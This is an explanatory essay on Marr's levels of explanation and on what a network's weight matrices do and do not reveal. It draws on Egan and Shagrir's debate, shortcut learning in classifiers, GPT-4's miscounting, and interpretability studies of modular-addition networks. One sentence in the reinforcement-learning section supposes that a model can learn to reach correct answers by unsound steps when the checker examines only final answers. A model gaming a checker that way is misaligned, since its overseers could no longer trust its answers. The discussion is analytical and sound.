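Because of rounding, a running system does not compute exactly the function f that the matrices determine. McClamrock discusses idealizations of this kind. An adder that fails only on astronomically large sums is still an adder for all practical purposes, but one that fails on everything above 7 is not. A language model in use falls somewhere in between. Its scores are usually very close to the exact ones, so f is a good idealization for someone who wants to know which words the model scores as likely, but a poor one for someone who needs the model to repeat an answer word for word.

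### The same multiplication from above and below

For a programmer writing graphics-processor software to multiply two large matrices, the multiplication is the task. The programmer has to decide how to cut the matrices into tiles, which core gets each tile, and in what order to add. A researcher studying how a model recalls the capital of France would treat the same multiplication as part of the machinery that carries out some step, such as raising the scores of French cities.

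McClamrock thinks that most complex systems can be described at several levels. One can describe a computer by the accounting task it performs, the Pascal or Lisp program it runs, its machine code or its logic gates. A Lisp program may call for the first item on a list without specifying how the computer finds it, and whatever finds it is itself a program. He concludes that a system could have more than one algorithmic level, and that the number has to be discovered. At each level, one can ask about the structure itself, what its parts contribute to the whole system, and how its basic parts work. Those basic parts may work by running another program, sometimes a virtual machine, which is a computer that exists only as software on another computer.

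Marr's levels then become questions one can ask about any layer of a system. The matrices are an algorithm relative to the chip and an implementation relative to the learned algorithm. Hamrick and Mohamed treated DQN and its vision network the same way. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for this in a footnote. A VAX usually follows serial algorithms, but it can simulate a parallel machine, and the relevant algorithm is parallel if one wants to understand the simulated machine.

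McClamrock also distinguishes grouping small parts into larger ones from describing a part by its role in the system without changing its size. Marr's levels combine the two. In the six-weight network, calling the first neuron "how far a exceeds b" describes its role, and treating both neurons as a single part that returns the absolute difference groups them. A matrix-by-matrix description does neither. Researchers who label the features of a language model are describing roles, while those who trace circuits are also grouping parts. A project can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

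Marr's levels still classify descriptions even though one description can sit on several of them, because its placement is relative, not arbitrary. The same woman can be a mother and a daughter, but not of the same person. Likewise, no one can treat a model's method of recalling capitals as the implementation of its graphics processor. McClamrock also insists that explanations at every level come close enough to what the system actually does and do not bury the important processes in irrelevant detail. A matrix-by-matrix description meets the first standard very well. It meets the second when the question is what the chip should calculate, but not when the question is how a model recalls a capital.

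A stricter reader of Marr could still object that his lowest level covers only physical realization, which excludes software running on other software. The matrices would then not be an implementation of anything, and none of the three levels in *Vision* would fit them well.

### Adders, multipliers and the level Marr dropped

Marr's earlier scheme did have a level for a matrix-by-matrix description. The abstract of Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* lists four levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware "at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms". In Marr's 1976 working paper, the bottom level covers how transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses work, and the level above it covers mechanisms such as adders, multipliers, and memories accessed by address or by content.

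A matrix-by-matrix description describes well what a forward pass uses. The network reads weights from memory, multiplies and adds, and attention works rather like looking something up by its content.

Marr illustrated the four levels with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Its theory is the same however one calculates it. One would use the fast Fourier transform algorithm with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers, but an optical method with a laser and photographic plates. The choice of algorithm depends on the problem and the available mechanisms, and the mechanisms depend heavily on the hardware.

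The Fourier transform can be written as a matrix. Multiplying a signal of 1,024 samples by that matrix in the ordinary way takes over a million multiplications, while the fast Fourier transform gets the same result with about 5,000. A matrix can therefore specify what to compute without specifying the method. It describes a mechanism only with the added claim that the machine multiplies and adds the entries one by one. Neural network programs mostly do this, but they choose the order of the operations, which caused the varying answers at temperature zero.

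Later writers have restored a similar level. LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* describes a four-level scheme with an architectural level, between algorithm and implementation, that specifies the basic capabilities an algorithm is built from. Vilas and colleagues put their level of primitives in the same position, and Hamrick and Mohamed considered splitting the algorithmic level in two for the same reason.

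The level between the algorithm and the hardware suits a matrix-by-matrix description better than any other fixed level. The description is below the algorithm, so the matrices do not show what the values represent, and reordering the neurons changes them. It is also above the hardware, so it can omit rounding and batch size. The fit is imperfect because an adder does the same thing in every machine that has one, while the weights differ in every network and contain nearly everything the network has learned. A program in machine code may be a closer comparison, since it combines standard operations with settings specific to that program. Marr also expected researchers to start from the problem and work down to the mechanisms, but with a trained network they start with the mechanisms and all the settings and have to work upwards.

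### A complete record of a microprocessor

Complete low-level information might be enough to recover the levels above it, given good tools. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this on a machine whose higher levels they already knew. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. The simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviors".

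In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damage to it. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the three games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The few hundred that remained mattered for some games and not others, because they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders and the games differ in how much they depend on each part. From these results, a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that the chip contained *Donkey Kong* transistors.

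Other methods produced accurate results that were no more helpful. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, and some patterns in the chip's overall activity followed its clock. These results did not lead Jonas and Kording to the explanation any computer engineer could give, that the chip fetches instructions and uses registers and adders to carry them out.

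The 6502 was in some ways an easy case. Because engineers had designed it, a readable description of its higher levels certainly existed, yet the methods failed to find it. A trained network might not have such a description. But the study tested particular methods, not whether the wiring diagram held enough information. An engineer who knows what adders look like could trace the connections in the same diagram and recognize one. Researchers are still building that kind of knowledge for trained networks, and induction circuits are one of the few parts they have learned to recognize.

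### "It's just matrix multiplication"

People sometimes mistakenly conclude that a language model can't reason or understand because it is just matrix multiplication. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the redescription fallacy in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The fallacy is to conclude that a system lacks a capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms that do not mention the capacity. They point out that by the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is only hammers striking strings. A cash register could not add, either, because it is only wires and transistors.

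The argument also needs the premise that nothing made of these operations could have the capacity. A low-level description is sometimes enough to prove this. If a network only multiplied by matrices, those matrices could be multiplied together into a single equivalent matrix, and no single matrix can compute the absolute difference of two numbers. A matrix that turns (1, 0) into 1 and (0, 1) into 1 must turn (1, 1) into 2, but the right answer is 0.

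Real networks do more than multiply their input by a series of fixed matrices. They also apply a nonlinear function, such as the rectifier, between one matrix and the next. With a rectifier, six weights are enough to compute the absolute difference between two numbers. Attention departs further from multiplication by fixed matrices, because it multiplies together values that the network has calculated from the input.

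Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks was of the legitimate kind. They claimed that operations without structured symbols could not produce a specific ability, recombining the parts of a thought. Their critics disagree, but the question is what such operations can do, so a proof or an experiment could help to settle it.

Exposing the fallacy removes one bad argument against the idea that a language model reasons, but it does not show that the idea is true. Anyone who thinks a model reasons still has to say what procedure would count as reasoning and give evidence that the network follows it.

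### What the matrices answer

The table assumes someone has all of a network's weights and formulas and nothing else. "In principle" means the answer follows from the matrices, but finding it requires either a search that may take too long or a hypothesis that someone has to supply.

| Question | Does the description answer it? | How to get the answer, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What output does this input produce? | Yes | Run the forward pass; rounding may tip a close choice between two words |
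| How would that output change if one weight were different? | Yes | Change the weight and run it again |
| How many multiplications does a run take? | Yes | Count them |
| What does the network do for every possible input? | In principle | There are too many inputs to try, and a short formula may not exist |
| Does any input make it produce a certain output? | In principle | A search, which may never finish for a large network |
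| Which of two procedures does it follow? | In principle | Someone has to propose the procedures and work out how they would differ inside the network |
| What does an intermediate value stand for in the world? | No | Information about what the inputs refer to |
| Why does this function suit the network's surroundings? | No | Facts about the surroundings and about what people use the network for |
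| Why did training produce these weights? | No | The training examples, the loss and the training algorithm |
| Why did the same question get a different answer today? | No | The number format, the batch size and the order of addition |
| Which chip holds a given weight? | No | A description of the hardware |

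## What the function is for

The weights of the absolute-difference network do not determine what its inputs measure or why anyone would want the distance between them. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. On one reading of Marr, a computational-level theory only has to specify a mathematical function, and whether the inputs are temperatures or sounds is not part of the theory. On another, the theory must also show that the function matches something in the world.

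### Thermometers and microphones

Suppose an engineer hangs two thermometers side by side in a cold store and feeds their readings to the network. They read 7 and 4 degrees, and the network returns 3. If the true temperature is t and the thermometers have errors e₁ and e₂, the readings are t + e₁ and t + e₂, so the network returns |e₁ − e₂|. The output doesn't depend on the true temperature, and an output of 3 means that at least one thermometer is wrong by 1.5 degrees or more.

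This makes the absolute difference a good function for a fault alarm. Plain subtraction would be worse, because an alarm set to ring above 2 would stay silent whenever the second thermometer read too high. The choice also depends on the cold store, where the thermometers hang in the same air and faults rarely affect both equally. If frost lowered both readings by 3 degrees, the network would return 0 and the alarm would not ring.

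Now someone connects the same network to two microphones two meters apart. A clap reaches them 7 and 4 milliseconds after a clock starts, and the network again returns 3. Sound covers about a meter in 3 milliseconds, so the clap traveled about a meter farther to the first microphone than to the second. For a distant clap, this extra distance equals the microphone spacing times the sine of the clap's angle from straight ahead. The sine is about 0.51, so the clap came from about 31 degrees off-center.

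The function works here because sound travels equally fast to both microphones. It suits a camera that only has to zoom out until the person clapping is in view. A camera that has to turn towards the person needs the direction, left or right, which the absolute value discards.

Someone who had only the matrices and the input (7, 4) could not tell whether the 3 indicated a broken thermometer or a clap off to one side. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (Egan, 1992) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Martin Davies. In this case, a part of one creature's visual system, the "visex", works out the shape of a surface from small differences between the two eyes' images. Another creature has a physically identical part in its hearing, the "audex", that works out a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two, neither creature would behave differently, and nothing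 inside them would change either. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational device.

### Egan: the theory is mathematical

Egan's reason is that a computational theory sorts a system's physical states by the part they play in its operations, not by what they mean. So two systems that perform the same operations on the same symbols are computationally the same, wherever they are.

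Egan acknowledges that theories of vision are full of claims about the environment. One of her examples is the vision scientist Shimon Ullman's assumption that moving things are usually rigid. Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough to recover its three-dimensional shape, provided that the points do not all lie in one plane. A visual process that relies on this works well in a world where most things are rigid. But for Egan the assumption is "in" the mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds when the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world where most things are not rigid, although it might often recover the wrong shapes there. On her view, knowing about the environment helps researchers find the mechanism, but the environment is not part of what makes it that mechanism.

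Egan thinks a mathematical description adds generality. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she describes a theory of reaching by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to get the required movement. A mariner who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can set a course by the same subtraction. Once researchers recognize the operation as vector subtraction, they can use what mathematicians know about it.

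Egan therefore distinguishes two kinds of content. The mathematical content of a state is the quantity it stands for in the function, such as a number or a vector. Its cognitive content is what it stands for in the world, such as the position of a hand. In the cold store, the network's output has the mathematical content 3 and the cognitive content "these thermometers disagree by 3 degrees". With the microphones, the mathematical content is still 3, but the cognitive content is a delay in milliseconds, so the matrices supply only the mathematical content.

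Egan calls cognitive content a gloss, an informal characterization that people choose to suit their purposes. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she explains that a theory needs some way to connect its mathematics with the ability it set out to explain, because people describe abilities in terms of things in the world, such as seeing where a cup is. A gloss provides that connection. It also lets us count some runs of a mechanism as mistakes, whereas without one the alarm's 3 is neither right nor wrong.

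A reader asked how a theorist can tell which correlations matter without already interpreting the internal states. Egan answered with the example of a frog's cell that fires at a small dark disc. The cell could represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, which all occur together in a pond. Someone studying how the frog survives has reason to choose food, while someone studying how its prey-catching works may prefer the small dark moving thing. Egan does not think there is a further fact about which interpretation is correct.

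### Shagrir: the function has to match the world

Many commentators think Marr's computational level only names the task in ordinary terms, such as "find the edges in this image". Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, think this reading would make the level trivial, because neuroscientists knew that some cells respond to lines long before Marr had a theory. They agree with Egan that the level describes what is computed as a precise mathematical function, but they think she neglects its other part, which explains why that function is computed.

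Marr's theory of edge detection covers both what the early visual system computes and why. He proposed that the system blurs the image slightly and then calculates a second derivative, which measures how quickly the rate of change in brightness is itself changing. If a row of brightness values is 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the differences between neighbors are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 6, −6, 0. The last list changes from positive to negative exactly where the brightness jumps. This sign change, called a zero-crossing, is only a property of the numbers, and Marr warned that "we have no right to call these edges" without a reason. The reason is that sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the boundaries of objects in our surroundings.

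Shagrir and Bechtel's most detailed case is seeing depth with two eyes. The brain has to match spots in the left eye's image with the spots in the right eye's image that show the same thing. With four spots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four of them are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system uses two rules. A spot in one image can match at most one spot in the other, and the difference in position between matched spots changes smoothly almost everywhere.

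Both rules work because of facts about the physical world, and nothing in the two images requires them. A point on a surface is in one place at a time, and matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world of spiky objects, depth would jump almost everywhere. A visual system that followed the same rules there would compute the same function, but it would not match spots correctly. Studying the neurons could show how a brain computes this function, but not why computing it leads to the right matches.

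According to Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, a why-explanation shows that the relations among a system's internal states resemble mathematical relations among the things they represent. The control of eye movements is an example from outside vision. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a brainstem network that receives signals for the eye's velocity and integrates them, adding up the velocity over time, to produce signals for the eye's position. An eye that moves at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second ends up 2 degrees from where it began, so the function the network computes mirrors the relation between the eye's actual velocity and position. A network that factorized numbers would not put the eye in the right place, because factorization does not relate the eye's velocity to its position.

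The microphones fit this account very well, because the difference between arrival times varies with the sine of the clap's angle and the network computes that difference. The thermometers fit it less neatly, since a zero can mean that both are right or that both are wrong by the same amount. Shagrir and Bechtel allow for such cases. They write that the "why" half of the computational level does not require an optimal function, and that a rule of thumb works as well as it does because it captures some real relation between a cue and an outcome.

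Marr's own example of a cash register is harder to fit into Shagrir's account. Addition suits a supermarket because of what shoppers expect, such as paying nothing if they buy nothing. That is a convention the register has to follow rather than mirror. Shagrir could treat the convention as the f′, but then the question of why the register adds becomes a question about what people accept, which is close to the kind of question a refused loan applicant has.

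### What is still in dispute

The two readings are closer than they first appear. In 1992, Egan accepted that a mathematical theory does not by itself explain why an organism succeeds, and must be supplemented with assumptions about the organism's normal environment. In her more recent summary, she calls this supplement the ecological component and includes it in a complete computational account. It consists of facts about the environment that explain why computing the function is enough for the ability in question. For the thermometers, these would be the facts about shared air and independent faults, which Egan and Shagrir would both want an engineer to know.

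Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning helps determine which function a system computes. A system can implement many structures, and *Content, computation and externalism* claims that content helps settle which of them is the computational one. Shagrir gives an example in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. An electronic gate's output voltage is high if either of its two inputs is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR. If low means "true", it computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. The gate can connect two pressure sensors to a robot arm. Wired one way, the arm moves when either sensor is pressed, and wired another way, it moves only when both are. OR explains the first behavior and AND explains the second. The gate is the same in both cases, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir proposes that this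 is what the voltages represent.

Egan answered in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts are causal facts about which voltages reach the gate and how it responds to them. She argues that these facts are enough to determine what the gate computes, without appeal to meaning.

The absolute-difference network has the same ambiguity. Given only zeros and ones, it returns 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. If 1 means "true", the network computes "exactly one of these is true". If 0 means "true", it computes "these are both true or both false". Both readings fit the weights equally well. Shagrir is right that something outside the weights determines which reading is correct. Egan also seems right that one can describe it without mentioning meaning, for instance by saying what the next piece of software does when it receives a 1. On both views, anyone explaining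 a network has to look at what happens to its output, for example to find out whether a bank's classifier outputs 1 for applicants who should be refused or for those who should get the loan.

Another objection, from Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, is that neuroscientists find the relevant states by looking for signals that correlate with what they take the signals to represent, so they attribute content first. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that the search has to start from a feature of the stimulus or the behavior. But in her answer about the frog, she maintains that a theorist can test which features an internal state tracks without assuming any interpretation of it. The disagreement is less important for a trained network, because researchers already have access to every state, but it still applies when they ask which of a billion numbers matter for recalling capitals.

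### Where a network learned and where people use it

Egan and Shagrir write mostly about abilities that people clearly have. In her account of reaching and seeing, Egan assumes that we succeed at these tasks, because this success is what the theory has to explain. We can't assume that a trained network succeeds, because it may work in the environment where it learned and fail where people use it, as a loan system trained in prosperous years may fail in a recession.

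Zednik's probably apocryphal story of the tank detector that learned to recognize the weather shows how this can happen. Suppose there were 200 photographs, 100 of friendly tanks in sunshine and 100 of enemy tanks under cloud. A network that relied on the shape of the turret and one that relied only on the sky could both classify all 200 correctly. Clouds did go with enemy tanks in those photographs, so the sky network's f matched a genuine f′. On a battlefield, both armies have the same weather, so on a sunny day the sky network would classify every enemy tank as friendly, even though its weights and f had not changed.

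Egan points out that separating the function from its surroundings lets us see why a mechanism might stop being useful when its environment changes, since the mechanism itself stays the same. An account that made the environment part of the mechanism would have to treat the sky network as two different devices, one for the photographs and one for the battlefield. But we need Shagrir's question, what in the world the function corresponds to, to notice that the photographs and the battlefield differ in a way that matters. The network's developers thought they knew the answer, and they were wrong. Bechtel and Shagrir criticize Marr for being similarly overconfident in expecting the relevant facts about the environment always to be apparent.

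In 2018, John Zech and colleagues documented such shortcuts in networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Networks could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time, and the source alone predicted the diagnosis well. Zech and colleagues scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861.

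A network trained on the combined images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. All the Indiana images came from one hospital network, so the model could not exploit differences between institutions. The study could not establish how much of the drop came from this, because X-rays and patients also vary between hospitals in other ways. A developer who saw only the 0.931 would have misjudged what the network could be used for. The correlation between hospital and pneumonia was real, like the one between clouds and enemy tanks, but no doctor would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis.

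### Why GPT-4 miscounted to 29

An explanation of what a function is for can also predict mistakes before anyone looks for them. McCoy and colleagues (2024) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where an answer's commonness doesn't affect whether it is right. They based this on the models' training objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Ku and colleagues took their own prediction from that study.

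When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. People write 30 more often than 29, presumably because they like round numbers. When GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words.

McCoy and colleagues derived the prediction from Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence for an answer with how likely the answer was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after reading a list of 29 letters, the model has evidence that favors 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 is ten times as common in text. Multiplying these gives odds of ten to two for 30, so a system that answered in proportion to the odds would say 29 about 17% of the time. For a list of 30 letters, the evidence and the frequency both favor 30, so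 the odds are twenty to one and the system would be right about 95% of the time. These results are close to GPT-4's scores, but it is easy to choose numbers that produce such a match, so it is no evidence for the theory. The example does show how modest uncertainty about the count can produce a large difference in accuracy.

Leaning towards common answers is sensible for a system that predicts text. Someone reading a smudged word should guess a common word over a rare one if both fit the visible ink. It is a bad policy for counting, because whether a list has 29 letters doesn't depend on how often people write the number 29. Like the sky network, GPT-4 went wrong because its function suited its training environment better than the one where people asked it to count.

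This explanation uses no information about GPT-4's weights, which OpenAI has never published. It predicts the direction of the errors but not their size, and it does not explain how GPT-4 counts. The two lists also differ in length, and 30 may be special to a model for reasons other than its frequency. The cipher result is important because the same pattern appeared in decoding, which has nothing to do with round numbers.

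Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish Marr's theories, which try to describe the function a system actually computes, from Bayesian models of the mind, which describe the function it should compute and assume that the real system comes close. McCoy and colleagues' analysis is of the second kind, since it describes a good predictor of text and infers that GPT-4 shares some of its habits. A system, like a person, can have these habits for more than one reason. Ku and colleagues note that language models and people both tend to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, although nobody trained people to predict the next token. Models might have picked up this bias from what people write, or the same pressures might produce it in both.

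### When a model also learns from rewards

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers train newer models in more than one way. After learning to predict text, a reasoning model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes whole responses, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. On a counting problem, a correct 29 earns the same reward as a correct 30. The gap between the two numbers should therefore disappear if only reinforcement learning mattered, and stay as it was if only text prediction did.

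McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 as its first model trained for reasoning. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate when the task or the answer was probable, and it also needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. The next-token objective therefore still explained part of o1's behavior, but less than it had for GPT-4. Developers have since trained many stronger models, so the size of the effect in o1 is a poor guide to its size today.

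Some of the improvement may have little to do with the new objective. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models chose between gambles. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they almost always made the rational choice. When they answered at once, they chose less consistently and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Writing out the steps lets a model do more computation before it answers. The training objective was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.

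Explaining why a reasoning model behaves as it does therefore requires describing at least two learning environments, the text it learned to predict and the problems on which it was rewarded, as well as the environment where people use it. Each learning environment can produce different mistakes. A preference for 30 suggests an effect of the text, while a habit of reaching correct answers by unsound steps suggests an effect of the rewards, if the checker examined only the final answer. Some developers publish a model's weights from both before and after reinforcement learning, so researchers can test both versions on the same lists of 29 and 30 letters. They would have to allow both versions the same length of reasoning, or they could mistake the effect of longer answers for the effect of the rewards.

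## Which procedure the weights carry out

GPT-4's errors in counting letters reveal something about the function it computes, but not how it counts. Even complete knowledge of a function leaves that question open, as the three-neuron network from earlier shows. In one line, its output is

2 × max(a − b, 0) − a + b

where max(a − b, 0) is what the rectifier makes of a − b. A little algebra shows why it agrees with the six-weight network whenever neither input is negative. If a is larger, the formula becomes 2a − 2b − a + b, which is a − b. If b is larger, the rectifier returns zero and b − a remains.

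The procedure a network uses affects how much an error in its weights changes its output. Suppose an engineer stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and one output weight ends up 1% too large in magnitude. For the input (1000, 999), the six-weight network then returns at most 1.01 instead of 1. The three-neuron network calculates 2 − 1000 + 999, so if its weight on a becomes −1.01 instead of −1, it returns 2 − 1010 + 999 = −9. It gets small answers by canceling large numbers, so a small error in a weight can change the output by more than the answer itself. The engineer could not have predicted this from f or from any number of tests on the original networks.

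### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have studied learned procedures most closely in networks trained on modular addition, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network reads two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer.

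The function, addition modulo 113, is known in advance, but there are many ways to compute it. One is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Another is to look up the answer in a table with 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. At first it answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as if it were using an incomplete table. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

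Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure behind the correct answers. The network's first matrix turns each number into hand positions on five main dials. Adding one to a number moves the hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn, just as each hour moves a clock's hour hand by 1/12. They call the numerators 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 the key frequencies. For each dial, the network holds the cosine and sine of the hand's angle, which together determine where the hand points. As the number runs from 0 to 112, both values rise and fall in waves, with 14 complete waves on the first dial.

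The attention and MLP layers then combine the positions of the two numbers, a and b. If w is the angle that a dial's hand moves for each unit, they approximately compute two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb  
sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

On a 12-hour clock, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Three hours is 90 degrees, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The angle-addition identities combine these values into a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which correspond to 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. No separate step is needed to subtract 12, because a full turn leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

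Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which the last matrices can calculate as a weighted sum of the two values above. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value. But one dial can barely separate it from some wrong answers. On the 14 dial, moving 8 units takes the hand 112/113 of the way round, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding up the scores from all five dials:

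| Key frequency | Score for the right answer | Score for an answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The table gives the dials equal weight, although the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

### Removing the dials

Nanda and colleagues found the dials by taking Fourier transforms of the matrices. The first matrix had noticeable waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The neurons' activity also matched the identities. The identity for the 14 dial requires equal and opposite amounts of cos wa × cos wb and sin wa × sin wb, and the researchers measured 44.6 and −43.6.

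They also changed the network to see whether it depended on the dials. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. But deleting the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

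Removing the other frequencies probably improved the network because they held remnants of what it had memorized. The improvement also means that the five-dial procedure, which accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, is an idealized description of the network.

The training history gives a real counterpart to the two small networks with the same outputs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss on both the training pairs and the test pairs stayed flat. Yet when the researchers removed the key frequencies from snapshots taken during this period, the loss on the training pairs grew steadily worse. The network was coming to depend on those frequencies for answers it had previously memorized, even though the answers themselves barely changed.

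### Slices of a pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and found that some used a different procedure. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also starts with dials, but it then finds the point halfway between the tips of the two hands instead of adding the two angles.

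On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1, and their halfway points fall on one line through the center. The halfway points for 10 and 3 and for 12 and 1 are both 15 degrees clockwise from 12, the first close to the center and the second near the edge. The halfway point for 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the dial that contains the halfway point.

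To do this, the network has to double the angle. Doubling 15 degrees gives 30, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is 30 degrees after a full turn, so both sides of the line lead to 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t, so the network can approximately double an angle by using absolute values. Two rectified neurons can compute an absolute value, as they do in the six-weight network. The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes easier.

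Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish sums on a dial when the two hands point in opposite directions. On a 12-hour dial, the hands for 1 and 7 are opposite, as are those for 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the center, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 hours, no two hands are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. On one dial in a Pizza network, each unit moves the hand 17/59 of a turn, so the hands for numbers 26 apart are separated by seven full turns and 29/59 of another, leaving them almost opposite.

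Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the Pizza network to one dial at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, and it got only 32.8% of the sums right with its main dial alone. It got 91.4% right with three dials, because pairs that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another. The Clock network's accuracy with one dial did not depend on the difference between the inputs, and it got every sum right with three dials.

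Both networks were transformers, but attention in the Pizza network gave every input the same fixed weight. When Zhong and colleagues gradually turned ordinary attention on, the trained networks changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. The two procedures do not cover every case, since only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out the procedures those networks used.

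### One algorithm behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a large clock into smaller ones. A clock with 91 hours can be split into one with 7 and one with 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. To add 50 and 51, one adds their remainders after division by 7, which are 1 and 2, to get 3. Their remainders after division by 13 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 on the 13-hour clock. The only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, so 50 + 51 is 10 on the 91-hour clock.

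Exact remainders do not work for 113 or 59, which are prime, so McCracken and colleagues replace them with groups of numbers that lie close together on a dial. In Nanda and colleagues' network, numbers 8 apart are neighbors on the 14 dial, so 10 is grouped with 2 and 18. On the 35 dial, numbers 42 apart are neighbors, so 10 is grouped with 52 and 81. Only 10 belongs to both groups. Each dial narrows down the answer, and the candidate that fits all the dials gets the highest final score. In practice the groups have no sharp boundaries, because a neuron responds less strongly to numbers farther from the middle of its group.

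They trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers and found that nearly all first-layer neurons followed the expected waves. Replacing the neurons with such waves left accuracy intact in most of these networks, although later layers of the deeper transformers needed more complicated waves. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the number of hours. However, a network with one layer and no learned first matrix uses every available frequency, and they don't know why. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features combined by trigonometric identities in a network that generates images, so the wave method also occurs outside networks that read numbers as symbols.

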